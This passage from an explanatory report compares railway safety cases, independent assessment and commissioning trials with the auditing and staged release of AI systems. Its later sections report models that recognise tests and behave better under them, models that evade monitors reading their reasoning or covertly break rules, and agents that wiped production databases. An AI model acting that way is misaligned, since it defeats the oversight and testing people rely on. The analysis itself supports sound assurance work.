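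The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is hard to dismiss. An AI with permission to release such an update could do similar damage without hiding anything.

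### The objection from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Aircraft engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. In many AI safety cases, developers instead argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing sufficiently dangerous. If developers leave out the established methods, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust theirs.

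Some of the criticisms concern the arguments themselves. In AISI's cyber template, for example, a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. Feakins and colleagues also question the focus on catastrophes. They ask whether an AI that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. It is also a hazard when the damage is smaller, such as when a company loses its order history.

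One proposal is for developers to start from hazards and record what they did about each one during training, at release and in use. If the hazard is that a model could help with weapons, for instance, the developer would record that it cannot remove all the relevant training data and that training the model to refuse is imperfect, and would list the further safeguards it added. Someone with the authority to do so would then have to accept the remaining risk.

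This would improve most AI safety cases, but testing would remain just as important. As Lee and colleagues note, developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, so tests of the finished model have to matter more than they do for an aircraft engine. Habli himself described the gap between process and failure rate in 2010, and even a good record of how a developer trained a model would not close it.

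### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They had treated it as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards open.

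Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a related criticism of AI safety cases, saying that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

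Feakins and colleagues reply that a rubber-stamp document, which they call "paper safety", is a safety case done badly. A good one gathers evidence about risks throughout development, which achieves much of what Greenblatt wants. This is true but offers limited reassurance, because the Nimrod team also had guidance on how to do the work well, and a company that wants to release its model has a strong incentive to read the evidence favourably.

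The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case accept that confirmation bias is a problem. They propose that outsiders write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system is not safe. This takes time. Each of the six reviewers spent about a day a week on the project for three months. Their work also supports the argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that writing the reasoning down makes its weaknesses easier to find. They could test the premise about human oversight against the CrowdStrike outage only because Google DeepMind had stated that premise openly.

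Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", a name meant to keep attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. A new name would probably have changed little if the same people had kept writing the documents for the same purpose.

The company with the database agent could manage a small counter-case. Before granting write access, it could ask an administrator who had no part in choosing the agent to write a page on how the agent is most likely to destroy data. Whoever wrote the safety case would then have to answer each point with evidence, such as a restored backup or a command that the database rejected.

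## Independent assessment

A supplier that has spent years on an interlocking wants its safety case to succeed, so railways have other people check the work. CENELEC divides these checks into verification, validation and assessment.

### Three kinds of check

*Railway applications*, the Norwegian edition of EN 50716, defines verification as confirming, from objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled. A verifier checks that the output of one phase, such as the route table, is complete, correct and consistent with what the team specified earlier. Validation means confirming that the requirements for a specific intended use have been fulfilled. The validator considers whether the software will do its job at the junction and whether the team developed it to the required safety integrity level (SIL). Assessment is an independent judgement of whether the software meets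 its requirements and is fit for its purpose.

Suppose the specification for a junction doesn't say that two routes cross. The programmers produce a route table that matches the specification, so the table passes verification. The validator should find the mistake by comparing the specification with the track plan. If the validator skipped that comparison, the assessor should notice, because the assessor examines the validator's work as well as the software.

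The assessor in EN 50716 deals only with software. CENELEC's draft of the new EN 50129 has a separate clause on independent safety assessment for the complete electronic system.

### Who may hold which role

CENELEC gives two reasons for separating the roles. People who share a misconception make the same mistake twice: a designer who forgot that two routes cross will also forget to test them together. And people who judge safety should not be under pressure from colleagues, superiors or commercial interests. Clause 5.1 of *Railway applications* sets more rules as the integrity level rises:

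| Rule | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and SIL 2 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers and validators do not specify, design or program the software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specifiers, designers and programmers neither manage the validator nor report to the validator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The validator is not the project manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designers and programmers are not the testers of their own components | – | Yes | Yes |
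| The project has an independent assessor | – | Yes | Yes |
| The validator does not report to the project manager | – | – | Yes |
| If a validator does verification work, another validator reviews it | – | – | Yes |

At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the validator informs the project manager of the decision but reports to someone else. This matters most when a project is late, because a project manager who has promised delivery by Friday may pressure a validator who still has doubts on Thursday.

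The assessor must be organisationally separate from everyone else on the project, but may belong to the supplier, the customer or a third party. Either the supplier or the customer may appoint the assessor. A large signalling company can therefore use its own assessment department, provided the department has no other part in the project.

The company with the database agent would need an assessor only if it lacked good backups. With good backups, Basic Integrity is enough, and nobody outside the project has to assess the agent. Two people could then fill all the roles: an engineer who chooses the agent's instructions and permissions, and an administrator who does the verification and validation and neither manages the engineer nor reports to them. This costs little, but it depends on someone having judged the backups correctly.

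### What the assessor examines

CENELEC gives the assessor access to all project documents throughout development and recommends involving the assessor early, partly because the assessor has to agree to the validation plan, which the team draws up at the start, and decide whether to attend tests. The assessor also writes an assessment plan, with pass/fail criteria and a way of dealing with anything that fails.

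Much of the assessor's work concerns how the team developed the software. The assessor checks whether the team chose suitable techniques from the tables and whether it applied each one to all of the software or only part of it. The assessor also examines staff competence and change control. If there is too little evidence, the assessor can ask for more verification or validation.

If one assessor has already assessed a component, the next does not have to repeat the assessment, but must check that it covered at least the required SIL and that the component suits its new surroundings.

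In the final report, the assessor lists every departure from the standard and judges how much each one matters, but *Railway applications* gives the power to authorise a release to the validator. An adverse assessment takes effect mainly when others act on it. The duty holder can refuse to accept the system, and the safety authority can withhold any authorisation the law requires. A supplier that ignores a serious finding may end up with a product that no railway can use.

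An assessor can also give way too easily, as the one on the Cambrian line did by accepting an outdated review.

### Assessment bodies and notified bodies

EU law also sets a common safety method for changes to the railway, under which an assessment body examines both the risk management process and its results. The proposer of the change normally appoints this body, and must do so at the earliest appropriate stage. The body may be external or part of the proposer's organisation, as long as it is independent and competent.

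To show competence, an assessment body usually needs accreditation from the national accreditation body or recognition by the state. The criteria include ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that carry out inspections. An assessment body can lose this status if its work deteriorates.

The proposer can disagree with the assessment body's report but must justify this in writing. The proposer then signs a declaration that all identified hazards are under control, so responsibility remains with the proposer even after a favourable assessment.

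A notified body has the narrower task of checking equipment against the EU's technical specifications for interoperability. A member state designates it and notifies the European Commission. For an ETCS computer on a train, the notified body would check whether the computer communicates with trackside equipment as prescribed, while the assessment body would judge whether the railway has controlled the hazards of putting that computer into service. The computer could meet every technical specification and still be dangerous on a line where the staff have no workable procedure for a radio failure. One organisation can hold both appointments, but the two assessments remain separate.

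### What outside testers of frontier AI can see

A railway assessor sees the whole project file. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of AI could only send a model questions and read its answers, as ordinary users can. A few evaluators, mainly government institutes, had more access. Assessments also focused on models, with little coverage of how the companies managed risk.

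A 2026 review of OpenAI went much further. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's code, the monitor's configuration and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and found several gaps.

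According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. On a railway, the assessor would normally want evidence of the repair before closing the finding. METR's review was a pilot of a single safeguard, so it was closer to a deep inspection of one component than to an assessment of a product.

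The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of special access for its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in which it tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

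Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for finding out what the models can do. However, the test did not measure how often the safeguards would stop an attacker, which a railway engineer would need to know to estimate the risk to the public. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they would succeed as reliably against a well-defended company.

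### Timing and competence

A railway assessor can object to a plan before anyone acts on it, but outside testers of AI usually start once a model exists, too late to question the choice of training data. They can still be useful. According to the UK government (2025), AISI helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used, and Brundage and colleagues cite problems that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before release. But most assessments cover a system at one point in time, and companies often update it without letting the testers examine it again. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

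CENELEC lists the competences an assessor needs, including experience of safety in the field and the ability to combine different kinds of evidence. AI has no established equivalent of a railway assessment body's accreditation. Testers can still be competent without it. The UK government describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body, and the institute also consulted the National Cyber Security Centre for its network tests. But a customer who receives a report from a less well-known tester has no simple way to check whether the tester was qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities, since few organisations know enough about biology, computer security and company governance to audit a developer alone.

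### Publication and the power to stop a release

The best AI practice is ahead of the railways in publishing results. Railway software assessment reports normally go to the supplier, the duty holder and the authorities, and the public seldom sees them. AISI published its results itself. METR published an account of its review, although the full 61-page report went only to OpenAI's research and security staff.

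Ordinary AI practice is less open. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' system cards often omit outside evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Confidential contracts usually set the terms of access, so readers may not be able to tell whether the developer had a say in what the evaluators published.

None of the outside testers in these examples could stop a release. Developers do set their own conditions for using a model. OpenAI, for example, required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. This is useful, but the company controls the evaluation and the pass mark, and employs the people who apply it. A SIL 4 validator also works for the supplier in most cases, but the supplier cannot change the rule that the validator must authorise the software.

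If outside testers had a veto, a mistaken result could delay a useful product for months, and developers might give less access to testers who could block them. On the railway, the assessor leaves the decision to a duty holder or an authority, which can weigh the finding against other evidence. In AI, nobody outside the company makes that decision, which is a larger gap than the testers' lack of a veto.

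### AI assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditors still have to trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Most of the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
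| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some view of the models' inner workings, safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
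| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL, unlike a SIL, describes only how thorough an audit is. Auditors working at AAL-3 could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They count an earlier METR review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's work at OpenAI does not clearly match any one level, because the reviewers saw far more than AAL-1 requires but spent only three weeks on one safeguard.

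The higher levels cover the whole company because a good result for one system can mislead. A developer may have a well-controlled public model but also a riskier internal version with wider permissions. The developer may also change the public model's tools or filters a week after the audit. A railway assessor can focus on one project because the equipment has a fixed boundary and a recorded version. To give similar confidence, an AI auditor has to look for versions the developer did not mention.

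Despite this breadth, the proposal does not cover the company with the database agent, because it applies only to developers of frontier models and not to firms that just use them. An AAL-4 audit of the developer might establish that the model seldom deletes files by mistake, but it would not reveal that this company protects its backups with the same password as its live data.

### When the supplier pays

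EN 50716 lets the supplier appoint the assessor, and a supplier seeking equipment certification normally chooses and pays the notified body. This gives good reason for concern. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard scandals as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where excessive self-certification allowed commercial pressure to override safety concerns.

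Frontier AI is especially vulnerable to this problem because it has so few developers. An auditor that offends one of them may lose a large part of its potential income. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access, because participation is voluntary and the developer can choose not to invite it back. Public funding frees AISI from relying on developers for income, but it still depends on them for deep access.

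The alternatives to having the supplier pay for assessment also have weaknesses. Governments find it hard to recruit and keep enough specialists. Customers would benefit from an audit, but a firm with a single database agent will not spend $300,000 on a report that the developer's other customers could use for free. An assessor inside the supplier's organisation may also know the product better than any outsider and find faults that an outsider would miss.

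The railway arrangement is defensible mainly because the assessor's report goes to readers with different interests. The duty holder will have to run trains with the equipment for decades, and the authority has no commercial interest in selling it. Neither gains from a lenient report, and both can challenge it. An accredited assessor also risks losing its accreditation if it repeatedly approves poor work. Frontier AI mostly lacks such readers and has no established accreditation to withdraw, so payment by the developer is a more serious weakness there than on a railway.

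Brundage and colleagues would tighten the rules on auditors' independence as the assurance level rises. At AAL-1, auditors would disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they would also need more varied sources of income, and their staff would have to wait before moving to or from a developer. From AAL-3, payment would have to come from someone other than the company under audit. Developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund that chooses the auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors.

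### Assessing without an agreed standard

When a SIL 4 team has not traced its code to requirements, the assessor can cite a mandatory entry in a table. AI auditors often have no comparable rule to cite when they find a safeguard weak, so two auditors may reach opposite conclusions, and a developer may hire the more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them. Until those exist, auditors would often have to judge a company against its own policies, which it can easily meet if it commits to little.

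The developer may also define the thresholds used to assess its model. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that level for Astra. AISI considers its later results consistent with a "Critical" rating, which is valuable outside confirmation, but OpenAI set the threshold.

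Even a good test of AI models may not stay useful for long. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks, and by December two models had beaten the hardest. AISI had expected that test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A railway can use the same table of techniques for a decade, but an AI standard that named particular tests could be out of date before it was approved.

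Supporters of assessing now can reply that much of the work does not need a standard. Whether an agent can switch off its monitor is a question of fact, and METR's reviewers could investigate it without an agreed definition of good monitoring. Computer security firms look for ways into a client's network without relying on a fixed checklist. Railway assessors also use judgement when deciding whether software is fit for purpose, and TÜV NORD found that the learned detector in safe.trAIn required even more judgement. People could later use the experience from early assessments to write standards.

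This reply is convincing for finding faults, but much less so for granting approval. An auditor needs no standard to show that a safeguard fails, but can call it good enough only if someone has already decided how often it may fail. Until the industry agrees on such figures, developers could at least adopt the railway's practice of putting the pass/fail criteria in the assessment plan. An outsider would agree to the criteria before testing starts, and the developer could not lower them after seeing the results.

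The company with the database agent can do this on a small scale. Its engineer and its administrator could agree in advance that the agent gets write access only if a backup restores completely, an attempt to delete a forbidden table fails, and the agent passes all 300 of its test traps. The administrator would run the checks and make the final decision. If the agent failed one trap, the engineer could correct the instructions and ask for a new test, but could not waive the failure.

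## Commissioning trials and staged release

An engineer and an administrator can agree on pass marks for a database agent and test it within a day, but a railway needs months to find out whether an installed signalling system meets its requirements. The railway's trials introduce parts of the real railway one at a time, and the other precautions are removed last.

### From the factory to the first passengers

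The names of the stages and the people who sign for them vary between countries, but a large project typically looks like this:

| Stage | What it can reveal for the first time | Who usually signs |
|---|---|---|
| Factory tests | Mistakes in the software and route table | The supplier's validator, often with the railway's engineers watching |
| Installation tests | Wrong or extra wires, swapped cables | The tester in charge on site |
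| Test trains without passengers | Radio gaps, interference from motors, real braking distances | The railway's and supplier's test managers |
| Shadow running | Disagreements with the old system in real traffic | The railway's signalling engineers |
| Trial operation | Staff mistakes, problems with the timetable, faults that take weeks to appear | The duty holder's operations managers |
| Entry into service | Rare combinations of weather, traffic and faults | The duty holder, after any authorisation the law requires |

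Engineers run most tests of the logic in the factory, where testing is quick and nobody can get hurt. They connect the interlocking computer to a simulator that imitates points, signals and trains. A junction with 40 routes has 780 pairs of routes, and the engineers can request every pair to check whether the interlocking refuses the conflicting ones. They can also pull out a circuit board halfway through a request, which would be too dangerous with a real train approaching.

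The simulator follows the drawings, however, so if an installer swaps the cables to two sets of points, the factory results are still correct but the junction is dangerous. Installation testers therefore compare the wires with the wiring diagram, and one of them stands beside each set of points while a colleague operates it from the control room. Test trains then expose the system to wet rails, hills that block the radio, and electric motors that can disturb a track circuit.

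In shadow mode, the new system receives live information from the track while the old one stays in control, as with the obstacle detector on the Stuttgart train. Engineers can compare the two systems' decisions over weeks of real traffic. But suppose the old system holds back a freight train that the new one would have let go first. From then on, the new system receives information only about the traffic that followed from the old system's choice, so nobody learns what would have happened if the freight train had gone first.

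Trial operation tests the staff as much as the equipment. On London's Elizabeth line, trains ran without passengers from May 2021, volunteers helped rehearse evacuations from that November, and the line opened in May 2022. A railway can also postpone a system that is not ready, as MTR Corporation did with new signalling on Hong Kong's East Rail Line. It made the start of service conditional on completing all the remaining tests and on government approval of both the signalling and the trains.

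EN 50129 adds safety qualification tests, which the supplier carries out in service. Until they are complete, the railway keeps other precautions in force, such as a lower speed limit or staff who confirm that a section is clear. These tests can expose a design mistake that only a winter rush hour would trigger, but they provide little evidence about failure rates. If one interlocking runs for a year (8,760 hours) without a dangerous failure, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of 3.4 × 10^-4 dangerous failures per hour, which is too high to demonstrate even SIL 1.

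### The missing wire count at Clapham Junction

The installation tests should have detected the loose wire that caused the Clapham Junction accident. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the report of the public inquiry, reconstructs how the wire went undetected.

On Sunday 27 November 1988, a technician was replacing a wire in the relay room. He connected the new wire to a fuse and should then have disconnected the old one at both ends. Hidden concluded that someone interrupted the technician just after he had pushed one end away from its relay, and that he later believed he had finished. The old wire stayed connected to the fuse, with its other end bare beside the relay. Hidden thought constant weekend work had probably dulled his concentration. In the 13 weeks before the accident, 28% of the workforce worked every day.

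British Rail's instructions required an independent wire count, in which someone other than the installer counts the wires on each terminal and compares the number with the diagram. At this fuse, the count would have been two instead of one. The supervisor spent the day working outside with a track gang and never entered the relay room. The testing engineer, who was filling the post temporarily, did only a functional test, in which he operated the equipment and checked that it responded correctly. He then signed a certificate stating that the instruction requiring the wire count had been followed.

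The equipment passed because the bare wire was not touching anything that day. Two weeks later, work on a neighbouring relay moved the wire back against its old terminal. A functional test can show that a circuit does what it should, but a wire count is needed to show that the circuit has no other connections.

Hidden described the testing engineer's work as the last line of defence. But nobody involved thought the count was their job, and Hidden found that the result would have been the same if others had done the testing that day.

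The PocketOS agent's access token was much like the extra wire. The token did no harm until the agent came across it, so the agent could have behaved well for weeks without anyone discovering the token. Scanning the agent's machine for stray credentials is the company's equivalent of the wire count.

### Test equipment left in place at Waterloo

A wire count also fails if testers explain away what they find. In August 2017 a passenger train leaving London Waterloo hit a stationary engineering train because a set of points was in the wrong position. Engineers on a rebuilding project had connected a test desk to the signalling to simulate equipment that was out of use. According to the investigators' slides, also titled *Collision at London Waterloo*, 664 wires connected the desk to the working railway.

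The test desk failed to simulate one set of points correctly, and someone added more wiring without the required safeguards. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) found that this wiring was still there when the line reopened. The wire counts covered terminals with extra wires, but nobody recorded a fault, which suggests that the testers left out any wires they took to be part of the test desk.

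RAIB feared that the railway industry was forgetting the lessons of Clapham, even though the procedures that followed the 1989 inquiry were still in force, as it pointed out in a later summary. An AI trial can also leave temporary arrangements in place, such as an administrator password that was set up to make testing easier and that nobody remembers to cancel.

### The Tsuen Wan line collision

Trials can cause accidents. In the early hours of 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station during tests of a new signalling system on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line. Tsang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that one driver was hurt and that service between Central and Admiralty stopped for two days.

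EMSD, the government department that regulates rail safety in Hong Kong, traced the collision to a programming error. The new system used zone controllers, computers that keep trains apart within an area, and had a third controller in case the first two failed. The third, a "warm standby", received only part of the active controller's data. When it took over from the first during the tests, the data for the crossover track at Central was missing, and the system let two trains enter the crossover at once.

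The contractor, Thales, had added the third controller to its standard design. It had not fully assessed the risks of that addition, and had not done as much simulation as it could have before the site tests. The operator, MTR Corporation, blamed Thales, but EMSD thought MTR should have been more vigilant and relied less on Thales. Tests with trains could resume only after EMSD had confirmed that the system was safe.

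The trial exposed the fault before any passenger depended on the system, but the test trains relied for protection on the system being tested. With a simple rule that kept one train away from the crossover until the other had left, the trial would have exposed the same fault harmlessly. The AI equivalent is trying out an agent on a live database, as Jason Lemkin was doing when the Replit agent wiped his.

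### How AI developers stage a release

AI developers also release their products in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, so it could watch for misuse of the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones. Today developers more often give a new model to their own staff first, then to outside testers and selected customers, and finally to everyone.

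Staff use the model for real work, which test sets represent poorly. Outside customers bring tasks the developer never thought of, and wide release exposes the model to many rare situations and to attackers with plenty of time. If something goes wrong, the developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

On a railway, a named person signs off specified tests before the next stage begins, whereas an AI developer sets its own criteria for moving on.

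### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has come closer to the railway's approach. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced that its AI system would issue initial prescriptions for acne to adults in the state. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne.

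ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | – |

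ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes a single approving physician, with daily reviews for the first 500 patients and a weekly sample after that. ABC News reports that Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage.

The physicians serve the same purpose as the extra precautions during a safety qualification test, and the state removes them only as results come in. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from certain state rules for twelve months and prohibits it from implying that Utah endorses its technology. Nolla must also keep test systems separate from production systems where applicable, and may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the law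 professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system may count as a medical device that needs federal review.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that under a draft Utah law of 24 November 2026, "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient. A review the following week, as happens after the hundredth patient, would not count, however thorough, because the patient already has the cream.

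### An earlier pilot that stayed in its first stage

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials called such pilot agreements "a controlled test" and declined to suspend this one because physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

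The first results suggest that it was sensible to stay at this stage for a while. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, over five months, the system proposed renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. At those rates, for every 1,000 requests, the system would propose about 65 renewals that a physician would not yet have approved. The same result would keep Nolla's system in its first stage.

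After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Disagreements between the company's system and the supervising clinicians carried minor-to-moderate risk at worst, according to the company's own analyses. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately and that ordinary patients' requests would be unlikely to reveal.

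### What 100 and 500 clean cases show

If physicians find no error in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the state can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it can be equally confident that the rate is below 0.6%.

Nolla's target allows some disagreement, so the real assurance may be weaker. At the same level of confidence, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10% with five disagreements in 100 cases, or about 7% with 25 in 500. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients.

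Sampling finds rare errors slowly. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them contains a serious error. A 10% sample would catch such an error about once in ten months, and the pilot lasts twelve. The rule about side effects helps only if the error causes a side effect that the patient reports.

These figures also depend on the first patients resembling later ones and on the physicians noticing mistakes. People who download a new app may be younger and healthier than average, and a physician who sees the AI's proposal first may be inclined to accept it. All this is probably good enough for acne creams, since the treatments are well understood and a patient can stop using them, but it would be much harder to defend for heart medicine.

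### Stages for the database agent

After passing its tests on a copy, the database agent could go through similar stages. In shadow mode, the administrator would merge duplicate records as usual while the agent did the same tasks on a fresh copy, and a program would list the differences. Next, the agent would work in the live database, with the administrator approving each merge. After that, the administrator would only need to review merges while they could still be undone, and later to check a sample.

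At 200 tasks a day, the agent would finish 500 tasks in two and a half days. The company should therefore also set a minimum duration, as Nolla did, long enough to include the end of a month and any other unusual event in the company's calendar.

The live stages would not show that the agent meets its target of one destructive error in 73,000 tasks. That would take about 220,000 tasks without such an error, or three years at this pace. Evidence for the error rate has to come from tests on copies, and the live stages are for finding out what those copies left out.

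### Models that recognise tests

These trials all depend on a system behaving in tests as it will in service. An interlocking cannot distinguish an empty test train from a full one, but some products can detect when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A language model could behave differently under test without anyone deliberately programming it to.

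In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues examined whether models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

Whether a model recognises a test matters for safety if this changes its behaviour, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that they had trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, o3 mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and when the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions became more common.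 Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests.

Anthropic reported a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such evasion makes the problem harder to measure, because testers rely heavily on a model's reasoning to find out whether it has recognised a test.

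Suppose the database agent recognises 80% of its test tasks as tests and is always careful in those. Only 44,000 of its 220,000 clean tasks are then evidence of how it behaves in service, so the company can claim one error in about 14,700 tasks instead of one in 73,000. If the agent recognises every test, the company has learned almost nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

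The opposite mistake, taking a real system for a test, is also dangerous. The agent running on Claude Opus 5 that destroyed a production database had mistaken it for a test database. A model that has worked with thousands of artificial databases in training might reasonably, but wrongly, treat a real one as another exercise.

### Remedies tried so far

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. In December 2025 OpenAI described tests in which a new model writes the next reply in a real conversation, with the user's identity removed. This gives the model few clues that it is being tested. The method is harder to apply to agents, because a new model may run a different command from the old one, and the tester needs the database as it was at that moment to produce the result. A company that keeps nightly copies of its database already has most of the data this requires.

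Researchers have also tried changing a model's internal activity so that it acts as if it were in service. Tim Hua and colleagues tested this in October 2025 on a model they had trained to write a certain kind of note in its code only during evaluations. Their adjustment made the model act as it would in service, even when the prompt clearly signalled a test. They could check the result because they had trained the difference in behaviour into the model themselves. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance what the difference is, or whether the adjustment has removed all of it.

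The company can also test the agent in service. Each week the administrator could add two fictitious customers to the live database, such as a mother and daughter with the same name and address, and see whether the agent merges them. If the agent cannot tell these records from real ones, it has to be careful all the time to be careful in every test. The company should also compare the agent's error rate in service with its rate in the trials. If the rate is clearly higher in service, the trials were not representative, whether or not the agent recognised them as trials.

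### Is internal use a trial?

Developers tend to treat use by their own staff as a step before deployment, with good reason. The users are experts who report odd behaviour, the company can switch the model off at once, and faults found this way never reach a customer. A strict gate before internal use might also mean developers learn about those faults later.

A developer's own agents may write production code, run experiments and help build the next model. If one of them damages a system or leaks a secret, the harm is the same whether or not the model is on sale. Internal use can also be widespread, since a company the size of Google has more internal users than many products have customers. Staff may not notice the harm. METR's review found gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents.

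California's SB 53 falls in between. It defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so internal use does not trigger a transparency report. Large developers do not need permission to start using a model internally, but they must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

The railway's distinction between trial and deployment is more useful than the one between staff and customers. Internal use is a trial if it is meant to answer a question, has an end date, and is limited so that a failure does no harm. A team that spends two weeks trying a new model on copies of its code is running a trial, but if engineers rely on the model every day to change live systems, the company has deployed it. An engineer who gives the database agent write access to the live tables has also deployed it, even if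 the engineer only means to try it. Because internal use can amount to deployment, OpenAI was right to put an alignment evaluation before internal use of GPT-6 Astra.

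## Changes after approval

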